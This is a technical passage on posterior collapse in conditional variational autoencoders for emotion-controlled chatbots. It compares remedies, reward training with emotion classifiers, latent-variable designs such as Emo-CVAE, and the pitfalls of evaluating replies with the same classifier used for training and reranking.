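The recognition network can easily reduce the KL penalty to zero by copying the prior network's distribution and disregarding the reply. Then z is only noise, and the decoder does best to ignore it. After this failure, called posterior collapse, the CVAE is mathematically a sequence-to-sequence model with some unused parts.

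Text models are especially prone to collapse because the earlier words predict the next one so well. In "ugh, traffic is the worst", a decoder that has the first four words can predict the fifth with little information from z. The recognition network also hasn't learned anything useful at the start of training, so the decoder quickly learns to rely on the earlier words, while the KL penalty pushes the recognition network towards the prior network. By the time z could be useful, the decoder may no longer respond to it. Bowman and colleagues described this problem in 2015 in a VAE they trained to generate sentences, and Zhao and colleagues found it in their conversational CVAE.

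Reconstruction loss can fall even during collapse, because the decoder may be getting better at using the earlier words. A more direct test is to give the decoder a z from a different sentence and check whether its predictions change. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) ran this test on a VAE trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. Under a strong KL penalty, the wrong z barely changed the word probabilities.

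### Keeping z in use

Bowman and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was to hide some of the earlier words from the decoder during training, so that it would rely more on z. Zhao and colleagues decided against this because hiding too many words can make the model worse. The second was KL annealing, in which the penalty has a weight that starts at 0 and rises gradually to 1. While the weight is low, the recognition network can put information into z with little penalty, and the decoder has time to learn to use it.

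Zhao and colleagues added a remedy of their own, the bag-of-words loss. A small extra network has to predict which words the reply contains, without their order, from the condition and z. It gives each word in the vocabulary a score f, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. For a reply with words y₁ to yₘ, the extra term is

log p_bow(y | x, e, z) = Σₜ log [exp(f_yₜ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)]

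where t runs over the words of the reply and j over the whole vocabulary. Training maximises L plus the average of this term. The scores are the same at every position, so the network cannot use "traffic is the" to predict "worst". It has to find the word from the message, the label and z, and z is the only one of these that contains information from this particular reply.

Zhao and colleagues compared the remedies by training four versions of a VAE on the Penn Treebank. These models rebuilt single sentences and were not conditioned on a message or label. In the annealed versions, the weight reached 1 after 5,000 batches of training examples. Perplexity measures how uncertain the decoder is about each word, so lower is better.

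| Training method | Reconstruction perplexity | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 122.0 | 0.05 |
| KL annealing | 111.5 | 2.02 |
| Bag-of-words loss | 97.7 | 7.41 |
| Both | 73.0 | 15.94 |

Without annealing or the bag-of-words loss, the KL divergence fell to almost zero at the start of training and never recovered. With annealing alone, the model encoded plenty of information in z while the weight on the KL term was low, but stopped using z once the weight reached 1, so training has to stop early to keep the benefit. With the bag-of-words loss, the model kept using z even without annealing.

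The fall in perplexity makes the improvement look larger than it is. Reconstruction perplexity measures how well the decoder predicts a sentence when z comes from a recognition network given that same sentence, so putting more information in z lowers it. Between the first and last versions, reconstruction loss fell by ln(122.0 / 73.0) ≈ 0.51 nats per word, but the KL penalty rose by 15.9 nats per sentence. The fall outweighs the rise only in sentences longer than about 31 words, and Penn Treebank sentences average a little over 20. The version that uses z most is therefore probably worse on the original objective L than the version that ignores it. The bag-of-words loss seems to work by changing the training objective, which suggests that collapse is more than a failure to find the best solution.

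MojiTalk uses both remedies, with one difference. Zhou and Wang raised the KL weight over six passes through the training data, but stopped at 0.5. Leaving out the bag-of-words term, the model therefore maximises

E[log p(y | x, e, z)] − 0.5 × KL(q(z | x, e, y) ‖ p(z | x, e))

Because this objective subtracts only half the penalty, it can exceed log p(y | x, e) and is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Zhou and Wang acknowledge this and compare the choice to stopping training early. They argue that a lower weight gives the model more freedom in generating text. But with half the penalty, the recognition network will put more information in z, and the values of z in training are likely to differ more from those in generation.

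Another remedy, free bits, changes the penalty to max(0, KL − κ), where κ is a threshold, so the model can put a small amount of information into z without penalty. In the Penn Treebank experiment with exchanged sentences, z kept more information with free bits than under the strong penalty, and a wrong z changed the predictions more.

Fleuret tested how large this allowance should be and found that too much information in z can be as harmful as too little. Each training example was a line of 64 underscores in which eight copies of a random letter replaced the underscores at a random position, and exclamation marks replaced some characters at random. The model was given the letter but had to choose its position. With an allowance of 1/64 of a bit per character, it behaved like a model with no latent variable. With a larger allowance, it stored the position of the letters in z, which is the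 kind of overall decision that a latent variable should represent. With a still larger one, it also stored the exclamation marks, and with the largest, it stored the whole line and generated incorrect lines.

### How much the message leaves open

Recent theory explains why collapse can happen even when training works perfectly. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, analysed a simplified CVAE in which every network is linear (it only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up), so that they could calculate the best solution exactly. In that solution, one of the numbers in z collapses whenever

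θ < β × η²

where θ is the amount of variation in one direction of the output that the condition does not explain, β is the weight of the KL penalty and η² is the variance of the decoder's noise. If θ is 0.4 and η² is 1, that number collapses at the full weight of 1 but survives at a weight of 0.3.

The more the condition reveals about the output, the smaller θ becomes and the more of z collapses. If the condition determines the output completely, all of z collapses, because nothing is left for it to represent. Dang and colleagues checked this with nonlinear networks that received the bottom left quarter of a handwritten digit and filled in the rest. Collapse was worst for the digit 1, which had the least unexplained variation, and mildest for 7, which had the most.

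Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for VAEs without a condition in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. Collapse occurs once the decoder's variance exceeds the data's variance in the direction of greatest variation. They describe this as a sudden transition, like a change of state in physics, and argue that collapse is not merely an optimisation failure.

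Neither formula gives a threshold for a chatbot, because a decoder that chooses words from a vocabulary has no such noise variance. The relation between collapse and the condition still makes sense for conversation. The question "What are you doing this weekend?" leaves a lot more for z to represent than a pause in a long story does, since the pause calls for little beyond "uh-huh".

Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern in CVAEs trained on telephone conversations. They grouped the contexts by how many types of reply were suitable, such as a statement, a question or a sign of listening. When many types were suitable, their models covered the range of suitable replies much better than a model without z. But the plain CVAE's replies were less often close to a suitable one, especially when there were few types, because variety then mostly adds unsuitable replies.

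In theory, the choice of condition also affects what z encodes. If the label already gives the decoder the emotion, encoding it in z adds little, so z can represent other aspects of the reply.

### Larger and pretrained decoders

MojiTalk's decoder was small, with 128 hidden units. Later researchers used language models pretrained on large amounts of text as decoders. These produce more fluent replies but need z less.

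Ruan and Ling built their CVAEs from BERT and still had to guard against collapse. They first trained the model without the KL penalty, then applied it only at every fifteenth step. Optimus, a VAE built from pretrained language models, was trained with a KL weight that rose and fell in cycles. According to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), this made its training unstable.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, explain why pretraining makes collapse more likely. A pretrained model already estimates p(y | x) well without a latent variable, so it can ignore an added z and keep making the same predictions. When the pretrained model already matches the data, no other solution does better on the standard objective, which rewards accurate predictions but not the use of z itself. The model also starts training very close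 to the solution that ignores z.

MojiTalk was already a small example of this situation, because Zhou and Wang initialised its CVAE with a fully trained sequence-to-sequence model. They called this vital, since the latent variable z is hard to learn when the whole model starts from random values. Starting with a decoder that can already write seems to help the model learn z, even though it also makes z easier to ignore. The bag-of-words loss and the reduced KL weight probably kept the decoder from ignoring z.

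Altabaa and Lafferty address this by training z to capture what the original model could not predict. In the reconstruction term, they give more weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. These tokens often occur where a text could continue in several ways. For example, the first words of a reply may determine whether its tone is sympathetic or complaining, which makes the words after them much easier to predict.

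They tested the method with Qwen2.5 models on tasks such as sorting and solving equations, where a program could identify which strategy each solution used. Standard training kept the solutions valid but left z unused or unrelated to strategy. With the new objective, the same z tended to produce the same strategy on different problems. This effect weakened when they reversed the weights to emphasise the predictable tokens. They did not test the method on conversation, where distinct strategies are much harder to define.

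Collapse is also a risk in newer kinds of model. *E-MoE* (2026) found that the latent variable in VADD, an earlier diffusion language model, came close to collapse despite annealing, with a KL divergence of about 0.14 nats per token. E-MoE's own latent variable, which takes one of a set of discrete values, stayed in use without annealing, at about 0.65 nats per token.

Discrete latent variables can also fail. In *Mixture of Decoders for Diverse Dialog Response Generation*, Du built a conversational CVAE with several decoders and a discrete latent variable to choose between them. Sometimes only one decoder learned properly, and sometimes the choice hardly depended on the conversation. Du then grouped the training replies by vocabulary and used the groups as labels for the latent variable. With three decoders, the labelled version produced 2,413 different two-word sequences, up from 2,106 without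 labels, but its replies overlapped slightly less with the human ones.

Two recent projects suggest that latent variables can still be useful in large models, provided that training keeps the model from ignoring them. Fleuret trained models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, using free bits, and reports substantial improvements on standard benchmarks. *VISTA* (2026) left an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unchanged and trained a variational encoder with 0.9 million parameters to infer a user's values from a few survey answers. The encoder's output, z, steers the large model. Even this small encoder used a gradually increasing KL weight and free bits.

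### What collapse means for emotional control

The emotion label is much less vulnerable to collapse than z. In MojiTalk, the 12 numbers that represent the emoji go directly to the decoder, and the KL penalty does not apply to them. If z collapses, the decoder still receives the message and the label, so it can write an angry reply for one label and a cheerful reply for another, but drawing a new z will no longer change either reply.

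Training also favors decoders that use the label. *Steerable by Design* (2026) proves that when a language model receives a control signal along with its context, ignoring the signal makes its predictions worse. The extra loss equals the information that the signal provides about the text beyond what the context already reveals. For a chatbot, this is the information that the label adds about the reply once the message is known. Using z brings a similar benefit, but the KL penalty, which does not apply to the label, can cancel it out.

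Ruan and Ling's experiments are consistent with this. Their plain CVAE, which gives the label to the prior network, the recognition network and the decoder, had an emotion accuracy of 84.29%. When they removed the label from the decoder only, accuracy fell to 30.85%. The label could still influence the reply through z, but evidently had little effect that way. A plot of the recognition network's values of z showed no grouping by emotion in either version.

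Even the 30.85% accuracy may be mostly luck. Ruan and Ling generated five replies for each message and label, and used the same emotion classifier to help choose the best one and to measure accuracy. If a model ignored the label and its replies had the same mix of emotions as the training data, at least one of five independent replies would match the requested label about 39% of the time, averaged over the eight labels. The real figure would be lower because replies to the same message tend to resemble each other.

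Ruan and Ling also tested a BERT model with a label but no latent variable, which is essentially what a collapsed CVAE becomes. Its emotion accuracy was 91.95%, higher than the plain CVAE's, and the largest difference was for anger (72.00% against 51.73%). But its replies were less varied, with 80.4% different from one another, compared with 97.2% for the CVAE. So a working z may weaken emotional control a little, perhaps because some draws of z lead to wording that does not suit the label.

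Training rewards the model for using the label, but only to a limited extent. A choice among 64 emojis can provide at most ln 64 ≈ 4.2 nats of information about a reply, and less when some emojis are much more common than others. For Ruan and Ling's eight categories, the uneven shares in the training data lower the maximum to about 1.6 nats. Wrong labels reduce the information further, as do replies whose wording shows little emotion, such as the polite "thanks" labelled with an eye-roll.

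## Making the label govern the wording

CVAE training rewards the decoder for predicting each word of the real reply, and most words are the same in any mood. In "ugh, traffic is the worst", an anger label helps to predict "ugh" and "worst" but not the three words between them. If it doubles the probability of both, the reconstruction loss falls by 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.4 nats, a small part of the 42.2 nats at which MojiTalk's CVAE finished training. A model can therefore get the topic and grammar right, miss the anger, and still do almost as well. In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) raised the same objection to learning by reconstruction in general, because it works element by element and sentiment is a property of the whole sentence.

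The training data add to the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that 73.7% of the emotional replies in ECM's data use only common words that leave the emotion implicit or ambiguous. When they added only an embedding of the label to a sequence-to-sequence model, it wrote the same kind of replies, with emotions that were hard to perceive. *Control, Generate, Augment* (2020) similarly reports that adding the attributes as an extra input to a VAE was "not sufficient" to make it write sentences with a chosen sentiment or verb tense.

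### Rewarding the right emotion

One remedy is to have an emotion classifier score the model's replies during training, and to adjust the model so that the scores rise. However, the training algorithm cannot trace a score back through the words of a reply to the model's parameters. This is because a tiny change to a parameter changes the word probabilities smoothly, but the chosen word either stays the same or switches to another.

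Hu and colleagues got around this by giving the classifier a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, instead of single chosen words during this part of the training. They gradually sharpened the weights until each blend was close to a single word. Their VAE generated short film-review sentences with a positive or negative sentiment. With 2,837 labelled sentences for training, 85.1% of its output had the requested sentiment, against 82.2% for a VAE that learned only by reconstruction. With 250 labelled sentences, the figures were 70.7% and 67.9%. The gain is consistent but small, and the task did not involve replying to messages.

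Zhou and Wang applied classifier feedback to conversation in the Reinforced CVAE, an extension of MojiTalk's CVAE. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning that needs only a score for each finished reply. The CVAE first writes a reply to a training message. A classifier, which they had trained on the same tweets and then frozen, estimates the probability that this reply goes with the requested emoji. This probability is the reward, R. The classifier also scores the real human reply for the same emoji, which gives a baseline, r. If R is higher than r, the algorithm makes every word of the generated reply more probable. If R is lower, it makes them less probable. The change to the parameters is proportional to

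α × (R − r) × ∇ Σₜ log p(y′ₜ | y′₁ … y′ₜ₋₁, x, e)

where y′ is the generated reply and ∇ gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make its words more probable. The coefficient α depends on where the requested emoji ranks among the classifier's 64 guesses. It is 0 if the emoji ranks highest, 0.5 if it ranks second to fifth, and 1 otherwise. Zhou and Wang reasoned that a reply with a high rank already expresses the emotion and needs little or no correction.

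Suppose that R is 0.30, r is 0.20 and the requested emoji ranks third. The weight on the update is

0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.05

so the words of this reply become slightly more probable. If another reply has an R of only 0.02, ranks twelfth and has the same baseline, its weight is 1 × (0.02 − 0.20) = −0.18, and its words become less probable. The rule is lopsided in general. An emoji that ranks second has a probability of at most 0.5, so no positive weight can exceed 0.25, while a negative one can approach −1. The Reinforced CVAE therefore learns more from its failures than from its successes.

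The reward takes no account of the message. "I'm so happy for you" would earn a good score with a cheerful emoji whatever the user had written, and Zhou and Wang warn that training on the reward alone could quickly reduce the model to generic replies. They therefore combined it with the ordinary CVAE objective, bag-of-words term included:

hybrid objective = CVAE objective + λ × reward objective

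They set λ to 1 and added the reward only after two passes through the data. The reward still has only a weak influence, because the CVAE objective gives the words of the real reply a weight of 1, twenty times the weight of the generated reply in the example.

The improvement was correspondingly modest. The share of replies for which the requested emoji ranked first rose from 41.4% to 42.1%, as measured by the same classifier that had supplied the rewards. Less common emojis gained more. But the model also began to string several sentences together into long replies. For the user who had lost their voice, the folded-hands emoji now produced "hope you had a speedy recovery man!", followed by two more wishes for good health. With a sad face, the reply digressed into an apology about not being able to go to Canada. Zhou and Wang attribute the problem to competition between the two objectives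 and expect a larger λ to make it worse. Another possible cause is that each extra good wish gives the classifier more evidence of the right emotion.

Later researchers had even less success with this method. *Dual-View Conditional Variational Auto-Encoder for Emotional Dialogue Generation* (2021) reports that the Reinforced CVAE was prone to collapse into strings of meaningless words, and that the reward rarely helped once the underlying CVAE was well trained. On MojiTalk's data, the reward raised accuracy from 29.8% to 30.5%. The paper attributes this partly to the classifier, because many emojis are too similar to tell apart. This explanation seems fair because MojiTalk's classifier ranked the writer's own emoji first for only 32.1% of real replies, so the reward was often misleading.

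Researchers have kept training on emotional rewards after moving on from these models. *RLVER* (2025), from Tencent, trains a large language model in conversations with simulated users and uses each user's emotion score as the reward. The goal is also different, because the score measures how the simulated user feels rather than the emotion in the reply's wording.

### Scoring the reply together with the message

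A reward can take the message into account if the network that computes it receives the message. In *An Adversarial Approach to High-Quality, Sentiment-Controlled Neural Dialogue Generation* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2019), a discriminator receives the conversation, the label and a reply, and estimates the probability that a person wrote the reply. This probability is the chatbot's reward. The discriminator continues to train alongside the chatbot, so any one trick for raising the reward soon stops working.

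Kong and colleagues used MojiTalk's tweets but sorted the emojis into two groups, positive and negative. A sequence-to-sequence model produced the requested sentiment 55.6% of the time, and adversarial training raised this to 64.4%. A CVAE without adversarial training reached 75.6%, and the two together reached 78.8%. The CVAE helped much more than adversarial training. The researchers suspect this is because adversarial training uses the chatbot's own sentences, which are generic and poorly controlled at first, whereas the CVAE learns from a real reply at every step.

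About three quarters of the tweets were positive, so if the test requested sentiments in that proportion, a chatbot that ignored the label and always sounded cheerful would score about 75%. The discriminator was also never directly trained to detect a mismatch between reply and label, because it saw human replies with their true labels and generated replies with the requested ones, but never human replies with the wrong label.

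*An Emotional Dialogue System Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) fills that gap by adding an emotion classifier to the discriminator, so the chatbot gets one reward for sounding human in context and another for expressing the right emotion. On Chinese data, the chatbot followed the labels better than Kong and colleagues' design. It also had a new encoder, so the classifier may not account for all of the improvement.

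Shen and Feng (2020), in *CDL*, also treated emotion and content as separate goals. They argue that strengthening emotion through extra terms in the objective makes safe, generic replies more common, because it puts too little emphasis on content. Their model learns both to answer messages and to reconstruct messages from answers, with one reward for emotion and another for content.

### Putting the emotion into z

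A plain CVAE loses most of its emotional control when its decoder no longer receives the label, because z conveys little of the emotion. In Emo-CVAE, Ruan and Ling left the label out of the decoder and made z carry the emotion instead.

| Network | Input in a plain CVAE | Input in Emo-CVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prior network | Message, label | Message, label |
| Recognition network | Message, label, real reply | Message, real reply |
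| Decoder | Message, label, z | Message, z |
| Emotion predictor | None | z |

The emotion predictor is a small extra network that has to work out the label from z alone. Training maximises

E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x, e)) + E_q[log c(e | z)] + E_p[log c(e | z)]

where c(e | z) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. E_q is an average over values of z from the recognition network, and E_p is an average over values from the prior network. The first two terms are the usual CVAE objective without the label in the recognition network and decoder. The other two are penalties for values of z that do not reveal the emotion. If the predictor can only guess among the eight emotions, each of these terms is ln(1/8) ≈ −2.08. If it gives the correct emotion a probability of 0.9, the term is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11.

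The recognition network now has to detect the anger in "ugh, traffic is the worst" itself and encode it in z, along with whatever else the decoder needs to write that reply. The prior network learns to turn the label "anger" into values of z from which the predictor can recover that label.

Emo-CVAE produced the requested emotion 97.9% of the time. This fell to 62.3% without the term for the prior network, and to 31.4% without either term. When only the prior network's term was removed, the emotion still had to be predictable from the values of z used in training, but not from those used in generation. The KL penalty is supposed to bring the two sets of values together, but evidently did not do so well enough, perhaps because Ruan and Ling applied it so rarely.

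Another version shows why they also removed the label from the recognition network. It was the same as Emo-CVAE except that this network still received the label, and it reached only 86.1%. Ruan and Ling suggest that the recognition network could copy the label into z without learning how the reply expressed the emotion. A plot of z for this version showed strong clusters by emotion, so clear clusters do not guarantee good control. In the full Emo-CVAE, the clusters blended into each other, with happiness next to liking and disgust next to anger.

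Emo-CVAE's advantage was greatest for anger and disgust, the two emotions on which the other models did worst. It reached 94.8% for anger, against 51.7% for the plain CVAE, and 97.7% for disgust, against 75.9%.

Other researchers have done the opposite and tried to remove the controlled attribute from z. *Control, Generate, Augment* aims for a z that stays the same when only the attribute changes, as in two versions of a review with opposite sentiments. Hu and colleagues pursued a similar aim by requiring their encoder to recover the original z from the generated sentence, whatever its sentiment. With this constraint, switching the sentiment turned "this is just awful" into "this is pure genius". Without it, the subject could change too, as when "the acting is bad" became "the movie is so much fun".

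Ruan and Ling reject this separation because they think emotion and content are naturally entangled in language. Their case is a good one when applied to conversation. A reviewer can change the emotion of a review by swapping one adjective and keeping the rest, but ECM's happy and angry replies to the late commuter ("Keep smiling! Things will get better" and "The traffic is too bad!") have almost no content in common. A single z that covers both emotion and content can represent which things people say when they are angry, but it doesn't let anyone change the emotion while holding the content fixed.

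The Dual-View CVAE falls between these positions, with one latent variable for content and another for emotion. During training, the content variable comes from the parts of the real reply most closely related to the message. The emotion variable comes from the inner layer of an emoji classifier, which gives more weight to emotional words. During generation, the emoji determines the distribution of the emotion variable. Using the inner layer avoids relying on the classifier's final prediction, which is often wrong.

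On MojiTalk's data, *Dual-View Conditional Variational Auto-Encoder for Emotional Dialogue Generation* reports an accuracy of 31.6%, slightly better than the plain CVAE (29.8%) and the Reinforced CVAE (30.5%). On a new collection from Weibo with 40 emojis, the requested emoji was the classifier's first guess for 14.2% of replies, down from 17.2% for the plain CVAE, but it was among the first five guesses for 59.9%, up from 46.2%. The paper attributes this partly to two very common and nearly interchangeable emojis, "[heart]" and "[love]". Using two latent variables seems to help the model get close to the requested emotion more often, but not to match the exact emoji.

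### Emotional words without a latent variable

ECM has no latent variable z, so it strengthens the label's influence within an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model. It feeds the label's embedding to the decoder at every word and adds an emotion memory and an emotion vocabulary.

The emotion memory addresses a drawback of a constant label, which is that grammar may suffer if the pressure to sound angry is equally strong at every word. Zhou and colleagues borrowed the observation from psychology that emotional responses are short-lived, and gave each emotion a store of 256 numbers that shrink as the reply proceeds. At each word, a "read gate" determines how much of the store reaches the decoder, and a "write gate" multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1. If the factor is always 0.6, a number that starts at 1 falls to 0.6, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.08 over five words. Training penalises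 anything left at the end, so the reply should have expressed the whole emotion by its last word.

The emotion vocabulary makes the choice of an emotional word explicit. ECM keeps words such as "lovely" and "awesome" apart from generic words such as "person" and "day", and calculates separate probabilities for the two groups. A weight w, which the decoder sets anew at each position, then combines them:

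p(emotion word) = w × P_emotion(word)
p(generic word) = (1 − w) × P_generic(word)

After "the traffic is too", the decoder might give "bad" a probability of 0.4 among the emotion words and "slow" a probability of 0.5 among the generic ones. The first is multiplied by w and the second by 1 − w, so "bad" is more likely when w is 0.7 (0.28 to 0.15) and "slow" is more likely when w is 0.2 (0.40 to 0.08). During training, an extra term in the loss raises w at positions where the real reply has an emotion word.

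ECM's replies to the message "A promise is what a cheater says to a fool" illustrate this mechanism. With the label "happy", it replied "I'm just a happy fool", and with "sad", "I am a sad fool", so little more than the emotion word changed. With "angry", it replied "Whatever you believe or not, I trust in it!", which contains no angry word and little obvious anger.

Zhou and colleagues' classifier found that 77.3% of the full ECM's replies expressed the requested emotion. Removing the vocabulary lowered this figure the most, to 73.1%, while removing the emotion memory lowered it to 74.9%. A model with the label's embedding but neither of these parts reached 72.4%, compared with 17.9% for a model with no label. The embedding therefore accounted for most of the improvement, at least as measured by the classifier.

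An emotion vocabulary also needs a dictionary of emotion words, and people can be furious without using any of its words ("You were late again"). *Dual-View Conditional Variational Auto-Encoder for Emotional Dialogue Generation* compares its model with ECM only on data with six broad emotions, because no such dictionary existed for dozens of emojis.

### Choosing among finished replies

Reranking improves control without changing the model. *Affect-Driven Dialog Generation* (2019) describes a sequence-to-sequence system that writes many candidate replies and ranks them by emotional content, length and how well a second model can reconstruct the message from them. The last test favors replies specific to the message, as in the earlier work on generic replies such as "I don't know".

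To get five candidates from a CVAE, Ruan and Ling drew five values of z. For the sequence-to-sequence models, which have no z, they forced each candidate to begin with a different one of the five most probable first words. They then kept the candidate with the highest score:

score = relevance + λ × emotion

Here λ is the weight of the emotion score. Relevance is a score between 0 and 1 from a BERT model that Ruan and Ling trained to distinguish real message-reply pairs from shuffled ones. Emotion is 1 if the classifier finds the requested emotion in the reply and 0 otherwise. For their main results, they set λ to 0.5. A candidate with a relevance of 0.55 and the right emotion scores 1.05, so it ranks above a candidate with a relevance of 0.90 and the wrong emotion. If λ were 0.3, the first candidate would score only 0.85 and rank below the second. Ruan and Ling tried values from 0.2 to 1.2,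 and for every model a larger λ produced the right emotion more often but made replies less relevant.

Reranking can make weak emotional control look strong. If each candidate independently had only a 31% chance of expressing the requested emotion, at least one of five would do so 84% of the time, which matches the plain CVAE's emotion accuracy. The true rate for a single reply is probably higher than 31%, because the candidates are not independent, but it could be far below 84%. Reranking still helps a developer who can generate five replies each time, as long as the classifier is right, but the 84% measures the whole system rather than the CVAE alone.

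### What stronger control costs

Ruan and Ling's results, all measured after reranking, can be used to compare control with relevance and variety. "Different replies" is the share of a model's replies that differ from one another.

| Model | Emotion accuracy | Relevance | Different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECM | 94.4% | 0.677 | 26.0% |
| Sequence-to-sequence model built on BERT | 92.0% | 0.879 | 80.4% |
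| Plain CVAE | 84.3% | 0.877 | 97.2% |
| Plain CVAE, no label in the decoder | 30.9% | 0.929 | 97.2% |
| Emo-CVAE | 97.9% | 0.885 | 97.2% |
| Emo-CVAE, no emotion term for the prior network | 62.3% | 0.897 | 97.5% |
| Emo-CVAE, no emotion terms | 31.4% | 0.913 | 99.1% |

ECM, which Ruan and Ling rebuilt for this test, matched the emotion label more often than the plain CVAE but reused a small set of sentences. The risk is that a model gives one stock reply for each emotion, which emotion accuracy alone would not reveal. The BERT-based sequence-to-sequence model shows a milder version of the same trade-off, probably because a model without z gives the most typical angry reply, which is usually recognisable as angry.

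In the experiments with MojiTalk's tweets, by contrast, the CVAE followed the label more often than the sequence-to-sequence model did. The networks were small and not pretrained, and the sequence-to-sequence versions barely followed the label. Given a positive label and a message from a friend who wanted to go bowling, Kong and colleagues' version produced "i'm so mad". It seems that z weakens control only when the model without z already follows the label well. Emo-CVAE's results suggest that even this loss of control is avoidable, since it had the best emotion accuracy in the table and as much variety as the plain CVAE.

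The loss of relevance is harder to avoid. Each time Ruan and Ling removed part of Emo-CVAE's emotional control, relevance rose, from 0.885 to 0.897 and then to 0.913. Removing the label from the plain CVAE's decoder raised relevance even more. The most natural explanation is that only some emotions suit a given message. Following the label sometimes means answering good news with disgust, when a model that ignored it could always answer with pleasure.

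Some of the rise may come from how the test uses relevance. Reranking keeps the most relevant of the five candidates when none has the requested emotion, but it may pass over a more relevant candidate when only some have it. The relevance model also learned from real conversations, in which people seldom answer good news with disgust, so it may give such a reply a low score even when the reply addresses the message well. Emo-CVAE beat the plain CVAE on both measures, so the trade-off is not fixed.

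A similar tension appears in a current type of model. In *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model with 7 billion parameters recall stored experiences, such as winning a first award, and the emotions that belonged to them. They compared naming the emotion in the prompt with adding a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model's internal activity towards the emotion. With no emotional control, emotion accuracy was 23.2%, and a measure of how well the answer supported the original facts was 0.353. Naming the emotion raised both, to 29.4% and 0.382. Using steering instead raised emotion accuracy to 40.1%, but the factual measure fell to 0.349.

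## Automatic scores: emotion classifiers, perplexity and variety

Most accuracy figures for these chatbots, including Emo-CVAE's 97.9%, come from software because reading tens of thousands of replies by hand would take too long. An emotion classifier checks whether a reply expresses the requested emotion. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts real replies, and word counts measure variety.

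### Scoring a reply against its label

To measure emotion accuracy, researchers generate replies with requested emotion labels, run an emotion classifier on the replies without the labels, and calculate how often it predicts the requested label. MojiTalk's classifier gives each of the 64 emojis a probability. A reply counts towards top-1 accuracy if the requested emoji has the highest probability, and towards top-5 accuracy if it is among the five highest. Zhou and Wang report both because some emojis differ only subtly in meaning. Random guessing would score 1.6% for top-1 and 7.8% for top-5.

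| Who wrote the replies | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence model | 33.9% | 58.1% |
| CVAE | 41.4% | 75.1% |
| Reinforced CVAE | 42.1% | 77.3% |
| Twitter users | 32.1% | 57.8% |

All three models score higher than the Twitter users, who chose the emojis themselves. A person can put a heart after "see you at eight", but nothing in those words would help a classifier predict it. A model tends to write the words that most often accompany a heart, which are easier to classify. A chatbot that imitated Twitter users perfectly would score 32.1%, so a higher score means the replies are more typical of their labels than real ones. A developer may want that, but it doesn't make the replies better than human ones.

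Emotion classifiers often have low accuracy on human-written text. In *EMOTIONS WHERE ART THOU*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained simple classifiers to detect emotions from the internal activity of several language models. Average accuracy on human-written texts in five languages was between 39% and 47%, depending on the model and on whether the texts were in English.

### One classifier with several jobs

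MojiTalk's classifier also supplied the rewards for the Reinforced CVAE and chose the best of five replies from both CVAEs. Zhou and Wang argue that results are meaningful even when the same classifier is used for training and evaluation, as long as it captures how emojis relate to each other. This argument is reasonable for comparing models that never used the classifier, but weaker for the Reinforced CVAE, which may have learned wording that happens to score well. The Reinforced CVAE leads the plain CVAE by only 0.7 percentage points in top-1 accuracy, so even a small effect of this kind could account for the difference.

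Choosing the best of five probably matters more. If a single reply has a 10% chance of matching its label, the chance that at least one of five independent replies does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

This is almost exactly the CVAE's score. Its five replies to a tweet are not independent, so a single reply probably succeeds more than 10% of the time, but the true rate could be anywhere between 10% and 41%. The sequence-to-sequence model reached 33.9%, apparently with one reply per tweet. The published scores therefore don't show which model follows its label more often when each gets one attempt.

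Selecting replies with a classifier also favours the classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies really express the requested emotion, and that the classifier recognises 68% of those but wrongly accepts 5% of the others. For single replies, measured accuracy is 11%. If the system writes five independent replies and keeps one that the classifier accepts, if there is one, measured accuracy rises to 45%, but the true rate rises only from 10% to 29%. A second classifier with different weaknesses would give a more accurate figure, because it would often reject replies that the first wrongly accepted.

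Ruan and Ling used the same classifier to label the training data, choose replies and score them. If it regularly mislabelled some harmless phrase as angry, Emo-CVAE would learn to use that phrase when asked for anger, and the classifier would score the reply as a success.

### Error rates on generated text

When a classifier's error rates are known, a standard formula can correct its score. If a is the share of correct replies that it accepts and b is the share of incorrect replies that it also accepts, then a true rate t produces the measured score

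s = t × a + (1 − t) × b

and solving for t gives

t = (s − b) / (a − b)

Ruan and Ling's classifier was right for 68% of human-written test sentences. Taking that as a, and assuming that b is 5%, Emo-CVAE's true accuracy would be

t = (0.979 − 0.05) / (0.68 − 0.05) ≈ 147%

This is impossible, and other plausible values of b also give impossible results. If the classifier recognised only 68% of correct replies, even a perfect chatbot would score 68%. The classifier's error rates on human sentences evidently do not apply to Emo-CVAE's chosen replies.

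The 97.9% score has two likely explanations. Generated replies may express emotions more plainly than human replies do, which makes them easier to classify. Or they may contain whatever the classifier associates with each label, whether or not a reader would find the emotion there. Either would produce the same score, so only human readers can tell which is correct.

Ruan and Ling asked six people to compare 30 pairs of replies in which the classifier had accepted Emo-CVAE's reply and rejected the plain CVAE's. Asked which reply better expressed the requested emotion, the raters agreed with the classifier in 59.4% of judgments, disagreed in 6.7% and had no preference in 33.9%. For pairs where the classifier had accepted only the plain CVAE's reply, the raters agreed with it in 42.8% of judgments, disagreed in 12.8% and had no preference in 44.4%. The classifier does detect something that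 people notice, but in more than a third of these judgments they had no preference between a reply it had accepted and one it had rejected.

### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity is calculated from the real reply to a message, so nothing needs to be generated. For a reply y of m tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × log p(y | x, e))

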